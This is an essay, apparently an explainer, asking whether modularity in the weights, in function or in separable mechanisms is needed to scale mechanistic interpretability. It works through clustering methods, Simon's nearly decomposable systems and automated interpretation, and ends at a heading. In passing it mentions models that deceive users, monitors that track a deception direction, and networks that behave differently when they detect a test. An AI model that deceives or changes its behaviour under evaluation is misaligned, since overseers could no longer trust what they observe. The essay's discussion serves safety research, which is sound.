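# Is modularity a prerequisite for scaling mechanistic interpretability?

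## What do modularity and scaling mean for interpretability?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network by working out what its parts compute. The usual comparison is with reverse engineering a compiled computer program. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah likens the network's parameters to the program and its changing internal state to the memory. Large programs are easier to follow when they are divided into parts, and some researchers think the same must be true of networks. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan called some form of modularity a "seeming prerequisite" for reading a network as a multi-step program. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "modular" means and on what people want from an explanation of a large model.

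### The parts of a network

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −0.5 that receives the numbers 2 and 3 has an activation of 0.5. Activations depend on the input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a network that classifies photographs, an early layer may respond to edges and a later one to wheels.

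Training sets the weights, which make up most of a network's parameters. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A model that predicts the next word has a loss of about 0.69 if it gave the correct word a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. Arranging the weights in a way people can follow does not in itself lower the loss.

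Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and ordinary layers of neurons. Attention layers, each made of several "heads" working in parallel, move information between positions in a text, while the layers of neurons process each position by itself. In "the keys to the cabinet are", attention can carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to the place where the model chooses between "is" and "are".

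A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If one neuron rises and another falls by the same amount whenever a noun is plural, the pair represents a "plural" feature that neither neuron represents alone. Olah admits that a satisfying definition of a feature is surprisingly hard to give, because a "car detector" seems to be a real unit and a "car and cat detector" an arbitrary mixture, yet both are functions of the input. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour, such as the neurons that detect wheels and windows together with the weights that combine them into a car detector.

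Networks can also represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the three directions point 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero removes this error. The method fails when two features appear together, because each then reads at half strength, so it suits features that rarely coincide.

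Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a network matter. They switch off a part, or overwrite its activations with values from a different input, and check what the model can no longer do. If the model still adds correctly but starts to write "the keys is", the ablated part had something to do with grammar.

### Three senses of modularity

Weight modularity concerns connections only. A network has it when its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a grouping by taking, for each group, the total strength of the connections that leave it, dividing by the total strength of all the connections its neurons have, and adding up the results:

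n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections leaving group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its neurons' total connection strengths. The score is 0 if two groups have no connections between them and 1 if every neuron sends half its connection strength to the other group. The score uses only the weights and does not require running the network, so it carries no information about what the groups do.

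Functional specialisation means that each group of neurons does a distinct job that a person can describe. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) start from an idealised network in which each group performs a single, different sub-task and the overall task needs all of them. From this they derive two properties to measure. A group is "important" if removing it harms performance, and "coherent" if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. Both are proxies, since neither shows that a person could describe what the group does.

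A network has separable mechanisms if its computation splits into parts, which may share neurons, and it uses only a few of those parts on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for such parts in the weights and tests them by ablation. If the network is not using a part on some input, switching that part off, wholly or partly, alone or with any other unused parts, should not change the output. The method assumes that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree, which the paper calls being modular. A network could in principle violate this assumption. Its computation would then be entangled, meaning that no division into parts would let anyone explain one part without explaining most of the others.

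A small hypothetical network shows how much these properties differ. It adds pairs of numbers and tells whether nouns are plural, using a few dozen neurons in several middle layers. The network is modular in every sense if half of these neurons handle numbers, the other half handle nouns, and no connections run between the halves.

Now mix the halves. Suppose, for this one arrangement, that neurons pass their totals on unchanged. Take a neuron that carried a quantity s for the sum and one in the same layer that carried p for the plural, and rewire them so that one carries (s + p)/√2 and the other (s − p)/√2. The next layer recovers s by adding the two and dividing by √2, and p by subtracting and dividing. Do this throughout, and the network gives the same answers as before, but every neuron now works on both jobs and has connections to both sets of inputs. Weight modularity and functional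 specialisation are gone. Mechanism separability survives, because on a question about numbers p is zero and the weights that carry it contribute nothing. (There is no superposition here either, since two quantities share two neurons.)

Real neurons bend or squash their totals, which makes mixing harder to undo, so whether trained networks behave this way has to be tested. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested small recurrent networks (which process an input step by step) trained on eleven tasks from neuroscience. They picked two tasks with nothing in common and checked whether removing one part of the network would damage only one task, and removing another part would damage only the other. In networks whose neurons squash totals smoothly between −1 and 1, parts made of whole neurons scored 0.00 on their index of selective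 damage, and searching for a better grouping raised this only to 0.08. Parts made of directions, found by rotating the activations, scored 0.37, which is a real separation but weaker than the 0.59 that whole neurons reached in networks with a different activation function.

Weight modularity can also occur on its own. Suppose the two halves of the imagined network connect only at the input and the output. For every question, one half computes the right answer plus a patternless number that depends on the input, the other half computes the same patternless number, and the output subtracts the second result from the first. The connections divide cleanly, but neither half does a job that anyone could usefully describe, and every question needs both halves. This example is contrived, but Béna and Goodman (2025) found a milder case in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource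 constraints*. They built a network from two modules of 25 neurons, showed each module its own handwritten digit, and set a task for which the modules ideally had to exchange only a single bit. Their score for weight modularity, Q, reaches at most 0.5 in this design. Even above 0.4, which means that fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between the modules exist, specialisation stayed weak, and it rose sharply only near the maximum. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), training that pushes weights into clusters also lowers accuracy, and the clusters do not take on meaningful roles.

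One more rewiring gives the network functional specialisation alone. Half the neurons translate either kind of question into a common code, and the other half turn the code into an answer, so each half has a clear job. But the other two properties fail, because the strongest connections run from one half to the other and every question uses all the neurons and all their weights.

The evidence for specialisation in large language models is recent and fairly strong. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons and ablated them. Accuracy on other tasks of the same kind fell by 25.9% on average, against 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. Neurons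 for different kinds of task were side by side in the same layers. The study identified which neurons mattered but did not measure how strongly they connect, so "modular" in the title refers to functional specialisation, and whether the weights are modular remains open.

### What scaling can mean

People who ask whether interpretability "scales" often mean whether a method runs on larger models at all. Han and colleagues use one that does, because it estimates the importance of all neurons at once. They studied models at least 350 times the size of the four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

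That comparison makes the method that needs less compute look better than it is, because a method can run on a huge model and explain very little of it. For example, we can know that a few neurons matter for arithmetic without knowing how the model adds. So scaling can also mean explaining a larger share of what one model does. Work on the small model is ahead in one respect here, because Bushnaq and colleagues split up the weights of all its layers. But the circuits in their case studies cover only two of the model's many behaviours, choosing a gendered possessive pronoun and closing a bracket.

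It also matters how fast the work of explaining a model grows with the model's size. If a model ten times larger takes ten times the work to explain, interpreters can keep up by adding people or computers, but if it takes a hundred times the work, they fall further behind with each new model. Olah's 2022 note gives a reason for hope, which is that a network's parameters are a finite description of everything it does. Nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size.

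A finite description can still be far too long to read. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, treats this as a separate problem from superposition that would remain even if researchers found every feature, and considers two possible solutions. The first is that features may come in families that can be described together. He mentions neurons that respond to a given word in a given language. A thousand words and ten languages would give ten thousand such neurons, but one rule with two variables would describe them all. The second is to have other AI systems do the interpreting. He thinks this may prove necessary, but it raises the question of why anyone should trust those systems. Automation reduces the effort of explaining each part, but does not by itself help with computation in which no part makes sense without the rest.

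### What an explanation is for

How much of this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict what a model will do on new inputs needs a faithful explanation, one that matches the network's computation as well as its output. A table of memorised sums and a rule for addition agree on every sum in the table, but only the rule gives answers for sums outside it. Separate parts help with such predictions if the new inputs use parts that someone has already studied, in combinations that do not change what each part does.

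Editing seems to need separable mechanisms more directly, because a change to one behaviour should leave the others alone. But the mechanisms need not coincide with groups of neurons. In the mixed version of the imagined network, altering a single neuron would disturb both sums and plurals, while altering the right direction would disturb only one of them. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the part of their small model involved in predicting emotions.

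Detecting a hidden flaw may require understanding much less of the network. If some direction in the activations is reliably active when a model is deceiving its user, a monitor can track that direction without anyone understanding the rest. But such a monitor catches only what somebody thought to look for. Much current work has still moved towards these more limited aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could address directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models to monitoring them and tracing the causes of misbehaviour.

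Guaranteeing a model's behavior is the most demanding goal for interpretability. Olah's 2023 example is the claim that "a model will never lie", which has to hold even on inputs that nobody has tried. He suggests that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate, but he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Even a small unexplained part of the model is a serious problem for such a guarantee, because that part could cause the model to lie.

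### The weak and the strong question

Olah argued in 2022 that the field cannot succeed unless activations break down into features that people can understand, whereas modularity may make the later work easier. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, he argues, but a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables is far worse. Although this suggests that modules are unnecessary, he also remarks that interpretable features would give "the ultimate kind of modularity", since each weight would then connect two things with known meanings, so part of the disagreement is about what "modularity" means.

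The remaining question has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is whether the computation must split into parts, wherever they lie, so that a person can understand one part without understanding most of the others. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that it must. The mixed network would meet this requirement, and only entangled computation would fail it. The strong form is whether the neurons themselves must form modules, with weights that cluster and groups that each do one job. If they must, developers may have to build or train large models differently before anyone can explain them. If only the weak requirement holds, existing models might be explainable, provided someone can find the parts.

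## Why might a network have to be modular to be understood?

Filan's case for modularity begins with size. The largest networks have trillions of parameters, Filan notes, and a single neuron can have connections to more than 10,000 others, so nobody can read such a network neuron by neuron. Somebody should still try to read it, in his view, because two networks can behave identically in training and then pursue different goals in a new setting. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs roughly like this:

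1. To foresee what a network will do in new situations, people need to follow the steps of its computation, as they would follow a program.
2. Large networks have far more parts than a reader can attend to at once.
3. In a system without modules, each part makes sense only in light of a large fraction of the others.
4. So people can follow a large network only if it has modules, each of which makes sense by itself and does a job they can comprehend.

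The argument depends mostly on the claim about systems without modules, which Filan makes in half a sentence and does not defend. If "without modules" means that the computation is entangled, the claim is more or less true by definition. But Filan also wants modules to be structurally separate, and in his experiments he looks for this separation in groups of strongly connected neurons. The mixed network described earlier has no such groups, yet someone who finds the right directions can follow how it does sums without knowing anything about how it handles plurals.

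Other researchers assume something similar, usually without mentioning groups of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes reverse engineering as breaking the model into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and then testing those hypotheses. The first step is not guaranteed to be possible. Eric Michaud gives a reason for optimism in a talk on *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. He grouped samples of text by the model's gradient, which is the change to the weights that would most improve the prediction on each sample. In one group, the correct prediction for every sample was a number that continued a numerical sequence. He suggests that language modelling as a whole may consist of many such sub-tasks, in which case it might be possible to divide large models into parts that people can understand. He adds that some of the groups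 were meaningless. A task might also divide neatly even if the network that performs it does not. Similar gradients suggest that the samples in a group rely on the same weights, but many other groups may rely on those weights too.

### Nearly decomposable systems

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made an earlier, more general version of the argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends only on aggregates of their behavior, such as averages.

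His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles, each with its own thermometer. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature. One thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours.

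The same structure appears in a table whose entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large if the two share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is at most some small number ε. Simon concedes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this structure, and that the fraction shrinks as we require a smaller ε.

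He nevertheless thinks they are common in nature, because complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. This may not carry over to neural networks, since training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling finished pieces. Rimsky (2023), in *A framing for interpretability*, offers a related reason that fits training better. Training proceeds by small local improvements, so it should more easily find algorithms whose parts each bring some benefit when they are added. That is plausible, but we can only find out whether it happens by examining trained networks.

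Simon's conclusion about understanding is close to Filan's. He writes that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely escape us, because working out their behaviour would exceed our memory and powers of computation. He leaves open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we fail to notice the rest. Interpretability researchers have reason to worry about the second possibility, because the circuits they have published are the ones somebody managed to interpret, and these may not represent the rest of the network.

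However, the building analogy has a weak point. The details of one room never matter to another because heat averages out, but signals in a network need not. A single connection could carry the information that the input is a test, and the neurons that receive it could then do something completely different. One group of neurons can therefore have a decisive influence on another even when that influence is narrow or numerically weak.

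Simon also had to make an exception for economies, because consumption is strongly linked to almost every other subsystem. Transformers have a similar hub, a shared set of running totals that every layer reads from and adds to. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post on Simon's ideas, also objects that some parts belong to several systems at once. A business lobby, for example, may influence both a government's policies and a company's strategy without being a component of either. A neuron that serves several mechanisms is in a similar position. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his account significantly incomplete by the standards of later complexity theory, but his reasoning about the reader's burden still holds for systems that are nearly decomposable.

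### Counting the interactions

Modularity could greatly reduce the number of interactions to study. In a network of 1,000 units, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the units form 20 modules of 50, each module contains 1,225 pairs, which makes 24,500 in total, and there are 190 pairs of modules. If each pair of modules has one interface to study, the total is 24,690, about 5% of the original number.

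All of this depends on the interfaces being simple. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of units between any two modules, so the description of each interface has to summarize 2,500 possible interactions. That is reasonable if one module passes the other a single quantity, such as the number of brackets still open, and the second module's behavior doesn't depend on how the first computed it. Interfaces can be somewhat more complex than this, since describing each one with ten quantities raises the total only to 26,400. But if each takes all 2,500, dividing the network into modules doesn't reduce how much the reader has to understand.

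Weak connections between modules can also add up. Suppose a network has 1,000 units in modules of 50, every unit is linked to every other, and links between modules are a hundredth as strong as links inside them. Each unit has 49 links inside its module and 950 outside. If the outside links all push in the same direction, their combined strength is 9.5 against 49, which a reader might ignore in a first approximation. In a network of a million units with modules of the same size, it would be about 10,000 against 49. For modules to remain distinct as the network grows this much, most of the links between them have to be missing or cancel out.

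The larger network has a second problem. Its 20,000 modules contain 24.5 million pairs of units, but there are about 200 million pairs of modules, so studying the interfaces takes about eight times as much work as studying the modules. A single level of modules thus only postpones the difficulty, which is why Simon's emphasis on hierarchy matters. Suppose the 20,000 modules are grouped by fifties into 400 larger ones, and those by fifties into eight. If one interface is again enough for each pair within a group, the number of interfaces at all levels together falls to about 500,000. The total is then about 25 items per unit, almost the same as in the network of 1,000, so effort grows in proportion to the size of the network rather than its square.

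(Alternatively, each module might communicate with only a handful of others, however many there are. The count would then stay manageable without any further levels.)

### Modules or a short description?

None of this shows that modules are necessary, and Simon gives a reason to doubt that they are. He argues that redundancy is what makes a complex system describable, meaning that we can infer some of its structure from the rest. A structure with no redundancy can't be described more simply than by reproducing it in full. To illustrate redundancy, he rewrites a square of 64 letters using 35 symbols by naming the blocks that recur.

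Weak links between subsystems are only one kind of redundancy on his list. Systems can also repeat a few kinds of part, as proteins do with their twenty amino acids. A change of notation may also expose a pattern, as when the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 becomes "start at 1 and keep adding 2". Neither kind of redundancy requires the parts to be independent.

A network can be simple to describe and follow without being modular. Suppose each of a network's 1,000 units receives the average of all the units' activations. All 499,500 pairs of units then interact with equal strength, so no way of grouping the units is better than any other. Yet the wiring can be described in one sentence, and a reader can follow the computation by keeping track of only one number, the average.

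Trained networks are far less uniform than this example, but it shows that understanding does not always require modules of neurons. Here the reader relies on a variable with a clear meaning, which Olah puts ahead of modularity.

A short description can still be hard to understand, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but point out that a zip file does not obviously help anyone understand the original. Rimsky similarly notes that stripping the layout and meaningful names from JavaScript makes the code shorter but much harder to follow. Someone can also learn the rules of chess from a single page without knowing which moves win.

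Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a different precondition for interpretability, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. A model may use many concepts that people do not have. People can learn some of these with effort or a good explanation, but they could never learn the ones the paper calls alien concepts, which threaten both forms of the principle. If a model's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, interpretability fails however well organised the network is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define which intelligences it covers.

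Explanatory Optimism requires less than Filan does. A network would satisfy it if its modules all did comprehensible jobs and combined in comprehensible ways, but the averaging network would also satisfy it, even though it has no modules. Weight modularity alone would not be enough, since a cleanly separated group of neurons could still compute with an alien concept.

But the principle also allows people enough time, memory aids and other tools. It implies that an explanation exists, but not that anyone could find or read it with the time and resources they actually have. A guide to a large model that took a thousand years to read would satisfy Explanatory Optimism but be useless to a company deciding whether to release the model. The argument for modularity is mainly about how much time and effort understanding takes, so the weaker principle cannot simply replace it.

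People disagree about whether networks have short descriptions at all. Rimsky expects that people can represent them as "more compressed, modular computational graphs". She argues that the world is itself modular and that human concepts already compress much of the data that networks learn from. She accepts that interpreting a network could in theory be as hard as breaking a cipher, but doubts that ordinary training produces such networks. A commenter on her post replies that superposition shows networks are already a compressed version of a complicated world, because training rewards them for fitting in as much of it as possible.

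The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rimsky uses "compression" to mean choosing what we care about and discarding the rest as noise, while the reply is about descriptions that keep everything. How much we can discard depends on what the explanation is for. A model may have no complete description shorter than its weights but still have a short description of how it closes brackets.

A complete description of a network can be longer than the network and still be easier to read. Suppose that 1,000 neurons hold 10,000 features in superposition, about 20 of which are present on any one input. For a given input, the reader then has to look at 20 features instead of 1,000 neurons. This helps only if the computations on those features are as separate as the features themselves. If they are, the reader can ignore most of the description most of the time, and its total length matters much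 less. So Filan's premises, at their most plausible, support the claim that a network needs separable mechanisms, but not that it needs modules of neurons.

### Do readable parts make a readable whole?

Even a network with perfect modules might still be hard to understand. In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) argues that if networks can be broken down into simple pieces, people should also be more hopeful about building modular systems from scratch. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that such structure has limited use unless we can reliably tell what the signals between modules mean. If one module sends another the number 0.7, we can trace where the number came from and where it went without knowing whether it stands for a probability, a position in the sentence or the degree of politeness. Olah makes much the same point about programs, in which the line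 y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y are.

There is some reason to expect the signals between modules to be readable. Two modules that specialise and then work together need a stable format, or the receiver could not use what it gets. Anyone who worked out that format could read every message in it, including those nobody had studied. Changing a message should also have fewer side effects than changing weights inside a module. On this reasoning, the 190 interfaces in the counting example are better places to start than the 24,500 pairs inside the modules.

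People may not be able to read a format even if it is consistent. Each pair of modules might also use its own format, which for 20 modules would leave us with 190 to decode. There would be fewer if modules that form late in training reused existing formats, which may be easier than establishing new ones, but this is a guess.

Wentworth objects more generally that interpretable pieces need not add up to an interpretable system, even when it is clear how the pieces connect. A person can understand how a transistor switches a current, how transistors form a processor, how a compiler produces code for it, and how to write and train a neural network from scratch. That person may still have no idea what is going on inside the network after training. Wentworth sees this as a problem for any plan in which ten thousand researchers each interpret one small circuit. Ten thousand circuits form almost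 50 million pairs, and somebody would have to work out which pairs matter.

Critics reply that people routinely build large systems that they understand. Chip factories have billions of components, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. They see getting from the parts to the whole as an engineering job that we broadly know how to do. But it is unclear how well anyone understands these systems, since the people who run them cannot promise that they contain no serious faults.

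A more important difference is that the kernel's developers divided it up so that other programmers could follow it, and documented the interfaces. Commenting on Krueger's post, Koen Holtman compares a trained network to a program that an amateur has tweaked until it passes every test. He says that software engineers who work on provable safety long ago gave up trying to prove such code safe. The kernel would be a good comparison for an AI system assembled from modules that its developers already understood. But if developers train a whole network and only encourage it to become modular, they still have to find out what each module does, because nobody designed it.

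The person in the transistor example knows only things that were true before training began, but everything distinctive about the network is in the weights, which training set. A transistor works the same way whether the computer is running a chatbot or a spreadsheet. A circuit that detects cars is a discovery about one trained network, and is more like a function in the kernel than like a transistor. The example therefore shows only that knowledge of the parts can be at the wrong level. It leaves open whether knowledge of circuits would amount to understanding the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat this as an unsolved problem, and compare it to the question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics.

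Neel Nanda's standard for success, from the same discussion, covers both the pieces and their combination. He would call an advanced system highly interpretable if its pieces corresponded to understandable concepts, and if people could trace any behaviour to several of these pieces and see how they fit together. In 2022 he thought this was probably not true of such systems, though a massive win if it was. The word "several" matters here. Fifty million possible pairs are much less daunting if each behaviour involves five circuits, because a reader then has ten pairs to examine. (Explanations of different inputs would still have to agree with one another before they could form a single account.)

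### Could AI systems do the reading?

So far the reader has been human, with limited attention. AI systems can read faster and perhaps hold more in mind at once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes an early step toward using them as readers. There were far too many meaningful combinations of neurons for people to map, so researchers used smaller AI systems instead. They found, for example, a combination that represented "God" in a model with only 512 neurons.

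How much AI systems can help depends on how the work of interpreting a network grows with its size. Suppose they could do a thousand times as much of this work as people can. If the work grows in proportion to the network's size, they could interpret a network a thousand times larger than people could. If it grows with the square of the size, they could interpret one about 32 times larger. If it doubles with every additional unit, as it might when each combination of units behaves in its own way, they could interpret a network with only about ten more units.

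Automation could make up for much of the missing modularity in the middle case, where interactions are mostly between pairs, but not in the case of the worst entanglement. If each new generation of models were three times the size of the last, the work would grow ninefold, and interpreters whose capacity grew tenfold would keep up. AI systems might also cope with modules of 50,000 units where people need modules of 50.

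Speed is also little help to someone who cannot tell whether they are making progress. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500. Without the clicks, a burglar who worked a thousand times faster would still need as long as 50 million billion attempts take at normal speed.

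Separable mechanisms also help an AI system that searches for an explanation, because it can propose an account of one part, test it by ablation and keep it if it passes. In an entangled network, a correct account of one part may look no better than a wrong one until the system has correctly explained most of the other parts. The automated method of Bushnaq and colleagues depends on separability too, since it assumes that a model leaves many of its parts unused on any one input.

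Commenters on Krueger's post also disagreed about what automated reading would achieve. LawrenceC suggested that researchers could help weaker AI systems understand a more powerful one. Scott Emmons objected that this would not solve interpretability, because people would still not understand the powerful system. Nanda replied that he did not mind who understood it, as long as the understanding was good enough to make aligned systems.

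Nanda's answer seems right if the aim is safety, but it leaves people relying on a report they did not write. If the network's mechanisms are separable, people can check the report piece by piece. For example, if the report attributes bracket-closing to certain parts of the network, they can switch those parts off and see whether the model loses only that ability. They can't do this if the computation is entangled. They could still compare the report's predictions with the model's behavior on new inputs, but they couldn't test every possible input.

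## Do ordinarily trained networks contain useful modules?

Ordinary training does not reward a network for being modular, so any modules arise as a by-product. In 2021, Filan, Casper and colleagues searched for modules in the weights of image classifiers by treating each network as a graph of neurons and applying a method that works on any graph.

### From weights to groups

The method treats each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge between two neurons. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of its weight, so −2 counts the same as 2. The method then searches for groups of neurons with a low n-cut, the score defined earlier.

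Suppose four neurons form a chain, one per layer, with connections of strength 9, 1 and 9. The natural split puts neurons 1 and 2 in one group and neurons 3 and 4 in the other. Neuron 1 has a total connection strength of 9 and neuron 2 has 9 + 1 = 10, so the group's total is 19, of which 1 leaves the group. The other group has the same totals, so the n-cut is 1/19 + 1/19, or about 0.11. If we group neuron 1 with 3 and neuron 2 with 4 instead, every connection crosses between groups and the n-cut is 19/19 + 19/19 = 2.

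Nobody can try every grouping of a thousand neurons, so the method takes a shortcut through linear algebra. Let W be the table of edge strengths and D a table with each neuron's total connection strength on the diagonal. The normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D⁻¹W

Applying L to a list of numbers, one for each neuron, subtracts from each neuron's number the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. Suppose the four neurons have the numbers 1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1. Neuron 1 has only one neighbour, so it gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The average for neuron 2 is (9 × 1 − 1 × 0.9)/10 = 0.81, which leaves 0.09. All four numbers shrink to a tenth of their size, so the list is an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue 0.1. A small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers, and here the plus and minus signs mark the two natural groups.

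(The only smaller eigenvalue is 0, which belongs to the list that gives every neuron the same number.)

To find k clusters, the method takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each neuron k coordinates. The k-means algorithm then sorts the neurons into clusters. It assigns each neuron to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its neurons, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

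Whether an n-cut score is low depends on the number of groups, k. In a graph without structure, each of k equal groups has (k − 1)/k of its connection strength going to other groups, so the n-cut is about k − 1. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 groups, and their networks scored about 10 to 11 before training. Dividing the score by k gives the average share of a group's connection strength that goes to other groups, so a score of 6 with 12 groups would mean an average share of one half.

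### Beating a shuffle

Training changes both the size of the weights and their arrangement, and a few very large weights could make a network easier to divide regardless of where they are. To control for this, the team randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network in the same way, and checked whether the original scored lower. The original would score lower than all of 100 shuffled versions by chance about 1% of the time.

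The small networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The team tested them before and after pruning, which removed 90% of the weights during further training. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than their own shuffles. Pruning increased clusterability, and so did dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The team also compared large classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs with 100 shuffles each.

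Another experiment used "halves" datasets, in which each image consists of two pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures have the same label, so either is enough to determine the answer. In the other, the answer depends on both, so a network might benefit from processing them separately before combining the results. This is a sensible test of whether the structure of a task produces clusters, but it is an easy case because the task divides so obviously in two. In his summary, Filan lists only training methods as promoting clusterability: pruning, dropout and a purpose-built penalty.

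A network can also beat its shuffles while its groups remain strongly connected to each other. Suppose a trained network scores 10.0 with 12 groups, and its 100 shuffles all score between 10.2 and 10.4. The difference is statistically convincing, but the average group still sends 83% of its connection strength outside the group, compared with 85% or more in the shuffles. Anyone who studied such a group alone would be ignoring most of its connection strength.

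The graph also omits two things that affect the computation: the signs of the weights and the biases (constants that neurons add to their totals). A large negative bias can keep a neuron off for every input, so its strong connections have no effect.

### What the clusters do

Hod and colleagues tested whether the clusters perform separate functions. They divided each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They clustered neurons by weights and, separately, by whether their activations rise and fall together.

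They measured a group's importance by ablating it and recording the drop in accuracy. More groups were highly important than would be expected by chance, but the typical group was often no more important than a random one. This can happen if a few groups matter a great deal and many hardly matter. In VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, ablating a typical weight-based group caused a roughly 50% larger drop in accuracy than ablating a random one. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the drop was only about half as large as for a random group.

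To test coherence, the team generated an image that excited all the neurons in a group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite them all, they probably respond to related features. Most of the clusters did better than random groups, but the advantage was only about 10 to 20% in the ImageNet models, compared with more than twofold for the activation-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 network. The larger advantage is less impressive because neurons that tend to be active together should be easy to excite together.

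The groups failed almost every test of coherence by class. If a group had specialised in cats, ablating it would have harmed the recognition of cats far more than that of lorries. In most networks, ablating a group spread the damage more evenly across classes than ablating random groups did. This rules out the simplest account, in which each module handles one class, but it does not rule out useful modules, because a group that detects wheels would help with cars, buses and lorries alike.

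Researchers learned very little about these networks from their clusters, beyond where it might be worth looking. Hod and colleagues describe their tests as a way to screen for groups that deserve study, and note that the tests don't identify a group's sub-task or its relationship to other groups. Three years later, Filan still described the clusters' exact role as unclear. His thesis ends with a case study of networks that predict rewards in a video game, in which he used standard feature-finding tools instead of clusters. Those tools exposed serious errors but did not explain the computation either.

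### Measuring what passes between groups

One response is that clustering should not be based on weights, because they show where signals could travel but not what the signals carry. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) therefore uses two modularity scores for recurrent networks, one calculated from the weights and one from correlations between neurons' activities. The two can differ, as they did in the two-module networks of Béna and Goodman.

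Information theory offers a more general measure. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that knowing X saves someone who has to describe Y. *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* (2020) divides the neurons of a layer into groups g₁, g₂ and so on, so as to minimise

J = Σ I(gᵢ; gⱼ), summed over all pairs of different groups.

However, high mutual information between two groups doesn't show that they communicate. Suppose one part of a network detects umbrellas and another detects puddles. Rainy photographs contain both, so the two parts have high mutual information even if no connection runs between them. Subtracting the information that both parts could have learned from the photograph doesn't solve this problem. The input determines everything inside the network, so the subtraction would leave zero bits even when one part relies entirely on the other.

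A proposed remedy is to intervene. Suppose neuron B is on for half of all photographs and neuron C always agrees with it. Researchers could switch B on or off by coin toss, regardless of the photograph, and watch C. One bit passes from B to C if C follows the coin, and none does if C still responds to the photograph as before. To measure modularity, they would look for the grouping of neurons with the least information passing between groups and compare that amount with the average across groupings.

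This measure is closer than the n-cut to what people mean by separate parts, but it would take a lot of compute. Even 100 neurons can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, so researchers would have to sample the divisions or search with a proxy that is faster to compute. A bit count also doesn't capture what the bits do, and a single bit can determine how the group that receives it behaves.

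### Groups of neurons in language models

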